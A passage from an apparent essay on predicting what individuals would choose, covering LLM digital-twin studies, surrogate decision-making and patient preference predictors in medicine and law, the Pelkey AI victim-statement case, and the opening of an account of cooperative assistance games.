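The two measures can give different results. In an invented example, four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

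| Person | Real answer | Guesses near the average | Guesses two points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 0.875 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

The guesses near the average are never off by more than a point, but they don't help predict who will answer higher than whom. The low guesses rank everyone correctly, even though each is two points too low. A few real answers would reveal that error, and adding two points to every low guess would make them all exact. Adding the same number to every guess near the average would not fix their ranking.

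A model can therefore be fairly accurate about Fred just because Fred is fairly typical. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality questionnaires, where many models gave answers close to those people in general would give. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

Park and colleagues reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everybody agrees with. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations both across questions and across people, using the Twin-2K-500 data and several models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and,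 for about half the tasks, no better than chance.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five.

One reported fault is "insufficient individuation." The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no personal data, but 0.252 away from the real person's. This is a serious fault if the twins are meant to represent a population, but not obviously one if they are meant to forecast a person's choices, because anyone who knows little about a person should guess close to the average. If guesses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the real answers, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is a fifth of the real answers'.

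Another is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic data (0.132 away) than to the real people's answers. Accuracy also differed between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.

The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with the people they represented, the twins expressed more trust, more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, and less concern about targeted advertising. They also reported using Netflix and TikTok less.

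The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people they modeled did not, and they failed to reproduce some common biases. They showed no tendency to stick with a default option in a newly designed experiment, although they showed a strong tendency to do so in a famous experiment whose result was probably in the training data.

Zhang and Ma found similar errors in other models. When asked how many African countries there are, twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max correctly answered 54 in 99.95 per cent of cases. In a story about a risky vaccine, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2 to 9.4 per cent for five models.

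These answers are poor evidence of what Fred would choose, because he does not know what the model knows. They are not good evidence of what he would choose if he did know it, either, because the model's knowledge shaped the answers but the procedure doesn't represent how Fred would react to learning the facts.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero did best overall, reaching a correlation of 0.232.

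They also compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method. Unlike the twins, XGBoost learned from other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 answers. That is impressive for a model that had seen no answers to the new question, but XGBoost's low correlation suggests that the 500 survey questions reveal only a limited amount about what people do in new studies. The true limit could be higher than 0.29, since 650 examples may be too few for XGBoost to find every useful pattern.

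People's inconsistency probably explains only part of the gap. If the new answers were as unreliable as the choice tasks used to measure risk attitudes, which had a reliability of 0.25, a perfect predictor could still reach a correlation of 0.5.

Prediction is also hard without language models. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they would be doing at 15. The best entries explained about 23 per cent of the variation in material hardship, 19 per cent in school grades, and less in the other outcomes. These life outcomes depend on many choices but aren't choices themselves.

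### Newer models and richer data

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested a more specific kind of knowledge about individuals. In many experiments, people randomly see one of two versions of a question, as with the two pension letters. A twin can reproduce the average difference between the versions without predicting which people answer unusually high or low for the version they saw. To measure the second ability, the researchers subtracted the average for each version before calculating the correlation:

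ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version they saw. E[Y | T] is the average answer among people who saw that version.

They applied this to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using its original GPT-4.1-mini twins, and found a median correlation of 0.028. In one experiment on framing, the average effect was similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

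These experiments may have been an unfair test of the twins, since little in a person's profile bears on how they respond to a puzzle about probability. The researchers therefore added a study in which party membership was directly relevant. In it, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The researchers tested six models, some of them newer than those in the earlier experiments.

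| Older and newer model | Average correlation for individuals | Average error in group differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 | 0.190 to 0.222 | 44.8 to 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 4 Scout | 0.017 to 0.111 | 80.4 to 69.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | 0.195 to 0.187 | 18.0 to 15.8 |

In all three model families, the newer model estimated groups' choices better, but predictions for individuals improved unevenly, and no model had a correlation above 0.222. Fuller descriptions of people did not reliably improve the group estimates, and they made Qwen3.8-27B's worse.

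Better use of the same data has brought modest gains. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganised each person's answers into categories covering their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. This raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4-mini. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which earlier answers matter for which new questions. With GPT-5.4-nano, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one wave of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 in another. The evidence that what it learns carries over to new questions is limited to questions about prices.

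Part of the problem may come from how companies train language models to be assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on 26 million responses from psychology experiments. Models trained only to predict text predicted people's responses better than versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The gap was wider in newer Qwen models. Most digital twins use models that have had this further training.

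Binz and colleagues also found that adding a person's age, nationality, diagnoses and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to predictions. The models could already see the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, which may have made such facts redundant.

All these models are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may do better. But the results so far give little reason to expect that a more capable model will automatically predict Fred's choices better.

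### Predicting groups

Forecasts about groups have a much better record, and some of them concern circumstances that did not yet exist. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues set out to forecast how many commuters would use BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. They asked 771 commuters how they travelled to work, and estimated from their choices how much weight people gave to time, cost and other features of a journey. These weights gave each way of travelling a score V, including the train that nobody could yet take. The probability of choosing option j was then

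P_j = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

If driving scores 2 for Fred and the train scores 1, his probability of taking the train is 27 per cent.

McFadden's team forecast that 6.3 per cent of commuters would use BART, a new railway. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2. McFadden admitted in his Nobel lecture that his team had been lucky to get so close. Still, there was good reason to expect the method to work for a new railway, because it described the train by features that people already weighed against each other when choosing between cars and buses.

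The same lecture shows that the model was much less accurate for individuals. In a later survey of 631 commuters, 39 used BART. The model gave those 39 an average probability of about 29 per cent of using it, and everyone else about 5 per cent. These probabilities are useful information about individuals, but anyone who had used them to identify the riders would have made many mistakes.

Groups are easier to predict than one person because errors about individuals tend to cancel out. If 1,000 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of joining a pension plan, the number who join will almost always be between 550 and 650. Even the best prediction about any one of them will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

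Language models can also forecast the average results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of many different Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It remained high for studies not yet published when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating known results.

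Models predict the sizes of the effects less reliably. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models overestimate them by a factor of 2 to 10. The paper's remedy was to fine-tune models, including Qwen2.5-14B, on 2.9 million responses. This brought the predicted spread of answers closer to the real one in unseen studies, which is again a result about groups.

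Even group predictions can be systematically wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A model that does this will be too confident that Fred agrees with other men of his age.

Weak predictions about individuals can still improve estimates about groups. Wei and Zhu combined real survey answers with predictions for a much larger number of people, and used the real answers to correct the predictions' average error. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers, the survey becomes about as precise as a survey 1/(1 − R²) times as large. An R² of 0.10 is therefore equivalent to having about 11 per cent more respondents. In practice, conventional models gave gains of about 7 to 12 per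 cent, and language models, including a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, gave smaller ones.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a general predictor of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024) as a "foundation model of human cognition" and published the work in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, and it improved predictions in some new experiments. In the 2026 study of post-training, it again predicted responses better than its base model in tasks outside its training set.

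Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it, and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point using an experiment in which people can either plan two steps ahead or repeat what was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the mix of planners and repeaters found among people, but contains no explicit mechanism for planning.

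For choices like those in the training data, someone who only wants to know what Fred will choose can judge a model by its accuracy alone. For unfamiliar circumstances, a known mechanism gives some reason to think that a prediction will still hold, as McFadden's weights for time and cost did. Without a known mechanism, the only evidence is success on other unfamiliar tasks. Centaur has some of that evidence, but all of it comes from psychology experiments.

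Centaur has not made better digital twins either. When Peng and colleagues used it in place of GPT-4.1, the twins did worse. The researchers suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model, or because of how they formatted the data.

### What happens further from the data?

Kinzinger and Hartmann report the best recent correlation for individuals, 0.59, using Qwen3-30B twins. Their most accurate model was Gemma-4-26B, at 78.8 per cent. Personal data raised accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points over a model with no such data, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study.

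The most likely reason is that Kinzinger and Hartmann's questions were closer to the data the models were given. They withheld 183 questions at random from a survey and gave the models answers to up to 728 others from the same survey, plus demographic facts. Many of the questions were about housing, work, income and migration. If Fred has said that he rents a small flat, several of his other answers about housing are not hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. The two studies also used different models, countries and kinds of question, so the drop from 0.59 to 0.20 can't be attributed to distance from the data alone.

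Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, used GPT-3.5 to list the costs and benefits in personal dilemmas that people had posted online. Other people then rated which option they preferred in several of these dilemmas, such as ones where being close to family conflicted with financial prudence. Participants' ratings of similar dilemmas explained 14 to 17 per cent of the variation in their ratings of a given one, compared with under 2 per cent for age and gender. Such ratings can therefore reveal something about how a person makes these trade-offs, but the dilemmas were other people's, and the participants did not have to live with the results.

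To support a claim about what someone would have chosen under other circumstances, a model's predictions must also change in the right way when the circumstances change. Zhang and Ma tested this with a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic. They told the models different dates and described real or invented events. The models usually recognised this information, but for three of the four it made almost no difference to accuracy. With Gemma-4-31B, for example, accuracy stayed between 78.4 and 78.8 per cent. If the models had responded to events as people do, a false account of them should have made the answers noticeably less accurate, at least on questions that the events affected.

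No study described here built a twin of someone, waited for that person's life to change a great deal, and then checked the twin's predictions. Long-running surveys would make this possible. The German survey, for example, has followed households since 1984, so researchers could build twins from the answers people gave before they lost a job or had a child, then use the twins to predict their later answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann used a single snapshot from 2023. Even this kind of test could only check predictions about changes that people actually go through.

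### Are the models calibrated about individuals?

If an AI can't be sure what Fred would choose, it should at least give the right probability. There is little evidence on whether digital twins can do this. Most studies record a single answer from each twin, so they don't show how often answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Park and colleagues asked for probabilities, but the Brier score they used combines calibration with the ability to tell people apart.

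Wang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting a model's error about group averages with real answers. With 500 real answers, they reduced GPT-5.4's error on the questions about political parties from 26.5 points to 3.7. The correction added no information about which individuals would differ from the average.

Asking the twin the same question a hundred times and counting the answers doesn't give a reliable probability, because the count depends on the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is. At a temperature of zero, a twin that assigns yes a 60 per cent probability answers yes almost every time. The count can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time.

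A useful model has to give different people different probabilities, as McFadden's did for BART, and those probabilities have to match what people do. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives everyone the group's average rate is calibrated too. In the Columbia study, adding hundreds of a person's answers to a few demographic facts made predictions hardly any more accurate. On questions like those, a justified probability for Fred would usually be close to the one for other people of his age, income and politics.

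## How do hospitals and courts decide what someone would have chosen?

Hospitals and courts have to judge what a person would have chosen even when the evidence is poor. Suppose Fred has a severe stroke, can no longer speak or understand what is happening around him, and then gets pneumonia. His doctors need to know whether to put him on a ventilator, and he left no instructions. In many countries they turn to a surrogate, someone who decides for a patient who cannot. If the surrogate is Fred's daughter, she has to make the choice he would have made if he were competent. Lawyers and doctors call this rule substituted judgment.

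*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides the rule into two parts. The first is the factual question of what Fred would have decided in these circumstances if he had been able to. The second is the moral claim that his daughter should make the same decision. She could be certain that he would have refused the ventilator and still doubt that she should refuse it for him, for example because he seems content now and no longer holds the views that would have led him to refuse.

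Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, traces the rule to disputes about money. In the nineteenth century, relatives of people who had lost their sanity asked courts for a share of the income those people did not need. Judges had no power to give the money away themselves, so they asked whether the owner would have given it if he had been of sound mind. Some asked what that particular man would have done, and others what any reasonable person would have done in his place. Later courts applied the rule to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment, even for people who had never been competent, for whom there could be no evidence of what they in particular would have decided.

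### Why should a hypothetical decision count?

The usual argument for substituted judgment is that it extends Fred's control over his life to a time when he can't exercise it. Broström and his co-author Mats Johansson disagree. People let competent adults decide for themselves partly because they tend to judge their own interests best, because choosing freely may be valuable in itself, and because they can take responsibility for the result. These reasons don't obviously apply when Fred's daughter works out what he would have said, since Fred isn't making a choice.

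The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about hypothetical agreements in 1973. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he found out that it was valuable. No court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday, because he never actually agreed to.

Broström suggests that substituted judgment is instead a way of showing respect. A daughter who tries to see the decision from Fred's point of view treats his outlook as mattering as much as her own. On this account, an honest mistake about what he would have decided does no moral harm. That seems too lenient, because if Fred had refused blood transfusions all his life on religious grounds, and his daughter consented to one after sincerely misjudging how firm he was, the transfusion would wrong him in some way, however respectful she had been.

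### How competent, and how well informed?

In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) point out that the factual question is also incomplete, because "if competent" doesn't specify how competent Fred should be or what else should be true of him. His daughter might imagine him as he was the week before the stroke, when he was depressed, or at his most capable, or fully informed and free from family pressure. These versions of Fred could give different answers, and the rule doesn't specify which one she should follow.

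What Fred knows could by itself affect what he would choose. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of older adults in Switzerland, found that people who overestimated how many patients survive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) were more likely to want it. The survey doesn't show that correcting the mistake would change their minds. But if it would change Fred's, his daughter has to choose between the answer he would have given and the one he would have given if he had known the odds.

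Another objection is that imagining Fred competent also changes his medical situation. If he were competent, he probably would not have had the stroke, so he would not want anyone to withhold treatment that let him go on with a life he enjoyed. Defenders of substituted judgment have used the theory of possible worlds to reply that they can limit the question to worlds where Fred has the same illness and prognosis but can understand and decide. The New Jersey Supreme Court had already done much the same in 1976, in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who was permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" before she returned to the same condition.

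This reply deals with the self-defeating version of the question, but imagining a lucid interval doesn't settle what Fred would know or how he would feel. If the closest possible world is the one that changes least, he would keep his last mood and his false beliefs about CPR. In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, Johansson and Broström (2011) accept that the possible-worlds approach may solve the logical problem, but argue that its supporters have not understood the moral reasons for asking the question. Those reasons determine what to hold fixed. Someone who wants to respect Fred's values has no reason to preserve a false belief just to keep the imagined world closer to the actual one.

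In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) aim for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even when he would have chosen differently. For example, they would not withhold drugs given by drip just because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse them. This policy is sensible, but it replaces the question of what he would choose with the question of what he wants. Someone must also decide which of his reasons are values and which are only fears.

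### How accurate are surrogates?

Researchers usually test surrogates with imaginary cases. They might ask a healthy person whether he would want doctors to restart his heart if he were in a coma after a stroke and unlikely to wake, then ask his wife to predict his answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and talking about treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

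Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. Many of the studies described the odds only in words, so the researchers had the rule predict that people would accept treatment when the outlook sounded good and refuse it when it sounded bad. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates scored above their average of 68 per cent.

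Surrogates may still know something about the individual. Suppose 78 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about those 78 and wrong about the other 22. Surrogates could also get 78 right by spotting 11 of the 22 exceptions and misjudging 11 of the majority. They would be no more accurate than the rule overall, but much more useful to a patient with unusual wishes.

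Broström objects that these studies do not test substituted judgment. They record what people say now about an imagined situation, which may differ from what they would decide in that situation if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Surrogates might predict that decision better than they predict the stated answers, but the same objection removes the main evidence that any surrogate or machine can predict what someone would have chosen.

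Surrogates may also project their own wishes onto the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. They said what a surrogate should choose if the patient had dementia and if the patient did not. People who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Overall, 39.8 per cent endorsed treatment for the patient with normal cognition and 21.5 per cent for the patient with dementia. Even when patients had left written instructions asking for treatment, people were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for those with dementia.

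The participants were not real surrogates and knew almost nothing about the patient. Without other information, treating one's own preference as weak evidence of what other people want is fairly reasonable. The result for patients who had asked for treatment is harder to excuse, unless participants assumed that those patients weren't thinking of dementia when they asked.

### From group statistics to a model of one patient

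If a crude rule can predict patients' choices as well as surrogates do, a better rule might outperform them. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would draw on large surveys that record people's age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion and other characteristics, and the treatments they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would link these characteristics to treatment preferences. Doctors would then enter Fred's details and learn, for example, that 80 per cent of similar people would refuse a ventilator.

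Later proposals added more personal data. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) credits a proposal by Camillo Lamanna with the idea of applying machine learning to health records and social media. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) later proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to interviews. A doctor could then ask this digital twin of the patient about the decision at hand.

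Starke was among the critics of this proposal, but went on to build something similar. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, reported the first working test, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. They predicted whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

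- a simple one that used demographic facts
- a clinical one that used information likely to be in electronic health records
- a personalised one that added richer information about the person's preferences

The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

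An accuracy of 70.6 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what share of the sample gave the more common answer. If 55 per cent wanted CPR, the model learned a good deal about how people differ, but if 70 per cent did, it learned almost nothing. The headline results compare the models with partners and with earlier estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Neither comparison shows how much the models learned about individual differences, because a rule that uses no personal information can also match surrogates.

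Earp and colleagues hope that language models will do better. In their 2026 paper, they cite simulations by Park and colleagues and say that accuracy of about 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure measures the models' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it can't be compared with the surrogates' 68 per cent. The questions were also mostly about social attitudes rather than medical decisions such as whether to refuse a ventilator.

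### Why are the predictions so hard to check?

Earp and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why a prediction about an incapacitated patient is hard to check. There may be no record of what he wanted. He can't answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and he dies, he will never be able to answer. If he recovers, his answer may differ from the one he would have given before, because the illness may have changed him.

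Recovered patients are also a misleading sample. Only those who had treatment and survived can say whether they approve of it, and those well enough to answer are more likely to be glad. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, then changed her mind and had the operation. At 18 she said she was glad, since otherwise she would not have been there. If she had kept refusing and died, nobody could have asked her whether she still agreed with her refusal.

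Random assignment can't solve the problem either, because doctors can't restore competence to a randomly chosen half of their unconscious patients. The best available test, which researchers already use, compares predictions with competent people's answers about imaginary cases. Earp and colleagues suggest also including people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict their choices from older data, ask them shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. This would make the test more realistic, though patients' wishes about their care can change even over a few weeks of illness.

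Wilkinson and colleagues add that this kind of validation can be circular. If people are bad at forecasting what they would want when seriously ill, a model trained and tested on their forecasts could score well by repeating their mistakes. They describe a possible remedy, which is to draw on the experience of people who have had the illness. If patients like Fred typically expect to find life on a ventilator intolerable but later find it bearable, a model could adjust his forecast. Someone would still have to decide which patients are enough like Fred, and whether the doctors should follow his forecast or the adjusted one.

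### Do statistics about other people respect the patient?

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They say that if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his condition, that is strong evidence that he would too. Many critics think withholding antibiotics on this basis fails to respect him, even if the prediction is right, because the statistic doesn't include any reasons he may have had himself. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin calls this the problem of naked statistical evidence, by analogy with a legal puzzle. If 90 of 100 prisoners took part in a riot, there is a 90 per cent chance that any given prisoner did, but most people would not convict him on that alone.

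The objection is weak on the factual question. If 90 per cent of similar people make the same choice, that is good evidence of what one of them would choose, at least until someone learns more about him. It is stronger as a moral objection, because people want more than accuracy from those who decide for them.

Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor partly to meet this objection, and they defend it in their 2026 reply to critics. They argue that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment even if nobody knows why. A language model can also offer reasons for people to assess. It might cite a 1990 email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. They add that the predictor would inform surrogates without replacing them, and that critics should compare it with real surrogates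 rather than expect certainty.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that these personalised predictors add nothing useful, whether or not the patient's records contain a relevant statement. If the records contain one, the family should read it directly, because fine-tuning discards the date, the audience and any sign that the writer was joking. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, so the objection about group statistics applies again. The answer will also sound like the patient, which makes it more misleading than a statistic presented as one. Marchegiani would rather use AI to search the records and show the family the relevant passages, word for word, including those that support either choice.

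The dilemma leaves out an intermediate case, in which a person's records contain hundreds of weak clues, none of them decisive alone. A predictor could in principle combine these better than a tired relative could. So far, though, digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers have predicted that person's choices in new studies hardly better than twins given a few demographic facts. For now, searching the records seems the better use of AI. John's family could find his email that way, without having to wonder whether it had influenced a prediction.

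Patients could settle part of the moral question themselves. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent supported using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent opposed it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people choose in advance between a surrogate and a predictor. A patient who chose the predictor would have actually consented to its use, even if its answer was wrong. If nobody had asked the patient, doctors would also have to judge whether he would have agreed to the predictor.

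### Would a warned patient have refused?

Courts often have to answer counterfactual questions about people who can testify. Suppose a surgeon fails to warn Fred that an operation carries a 1 per cent risk of paralysis, and it paralyses him. To win compensation for the paralysis, Fred generally has to show that he would have refused the operation if he had known about the risk. This should be one of the easier cases, because the hypothetical is clear and changes only one piece of information. But Fred now knows how the operation turned out, and he will get money if the court believes he would have refused.

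*Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a young man who became paralysed after back surgery. The court worried that a patient's testimony about what he would have done if told of the risks "hardly represents more than a guess", and that hindsight and bitterness might distort it. It therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information. The patient can still testify, but the answer does not depend on whether the jury believes him.

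New South Wales, in Australia, takes the opposite approach but has the same concern about testimony. Its Civil Liability Act 2002 requires courts to decide what the particular patient would have done, in light of all the circumstances. But it bars anything he said about this after the injury, unless the statement goes against his interest. So the court can't use Fred's claim that he would have refused, but it can use an admission that he would have gone ahead anyway. The judge has to rely on other evidence, such as how much pain he was in, what he told friends beforehand and how he had dealt with similar risks.

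The two rules fail in different cases. Suppose nine patients in ten would accept the risk, but Fred would have refused because of an unusual dread of paralysis. Under *Canterbury* he will probably lose, because a prudent person would have accepted. The test works like a predictor that always guesses the majority answer. In New South Wales he can win, but only if he left evidence of his dread before the operation, because the court would exclude his own testimony about what he would have chosen. The New South Wales rule may still be better for finding out what an individual would have done, since it excludes only the testimony most open to distortion.

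Both courts must also turn a probability into a yes or a no. In a civil claim, Fred proves that he would have refused if the evidence makes it 55 per cent likely, but not if it makes it only 45 per cent likely. American courts have often set a higher standard for withdrawing life support, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone withdrew treatment.

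Knowing what a patient would have chosen may not settle who should pay. In *Wallace v Kam* (2013), a surgeon in New South Wales had failed to mention two risks, temporary nerve damage and permanent paralysis. Only the nerve damage occurred. The trial judge found that the patient would have accepted that risk if the surgeon had mentioned it alone. The High Court of Australia was willing to assume that he would have refused the operation, and so avoided the nerve damage, if he had heard about both. It still held that the surgeon did not have to pay, because the patient should not be compensated for harm from a risk he would have accepted.

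### Christopher Pelkey's AI statement

In May 2025, an Arizona court heard a statement written in the voice of Christopher Pelkey, who had died four years earlier. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Pelkey at a red light in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write her own statement for the sentencing, but she could hear in her head what her brother would say, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). She wrote it down, and her family used AI to make a video in which his likeness spoke her words, forgiving Horcasitas and saying that the two might have been friends in another life.

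Wales made the claim about what Pelkey would have said, and the AI supplied only his face and voice. Like the question about an unconscious patient, the claim rests on an odd premise, because if Pelkey had been alive to speak, there would have been no killing to forgive. It also conflicted with the wishes of his family, who had asked for the maximum sentence, according to Newsday. Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said the forgiveness seemed genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

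On appeal, the prosecution and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). They also argued that it portrayed Pelkey's character accurately (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey but found the AI-generated part too unreliable. The court's reason was that this part presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him, and telling the judge it was artificial did not fix this. The court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that Lang had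 relied on it and that this made the sentencing unfair.

A more accurate prediction might not have changed the result. If a language model had written the script from thousands of Pelkey's messages, the words might have been closer to what he would have said, but the video would still have presented a statement he never made as his own. The ruling does not stop his sister from telling a judge what she believes he would have felt. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again, and that Wales is prepared to read the video's script aloud herself.

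## Can an AI infer what people want from what they choose?

Even if a hospital knew that a patient would refuse a drip because he fears needles, it would still have to work out whether he wants the drug the drip delivers. The machine in an assistance game has the same kind of task with every choice it observes.

### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human and a robot who each choose actions in a shared environment and receive the same reward. The size of the reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Because they share the reward, the robot gains nothing by pursuing other aims, and it is in the human's interest to make θ easy to infer.

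"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she does better to make one of each. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

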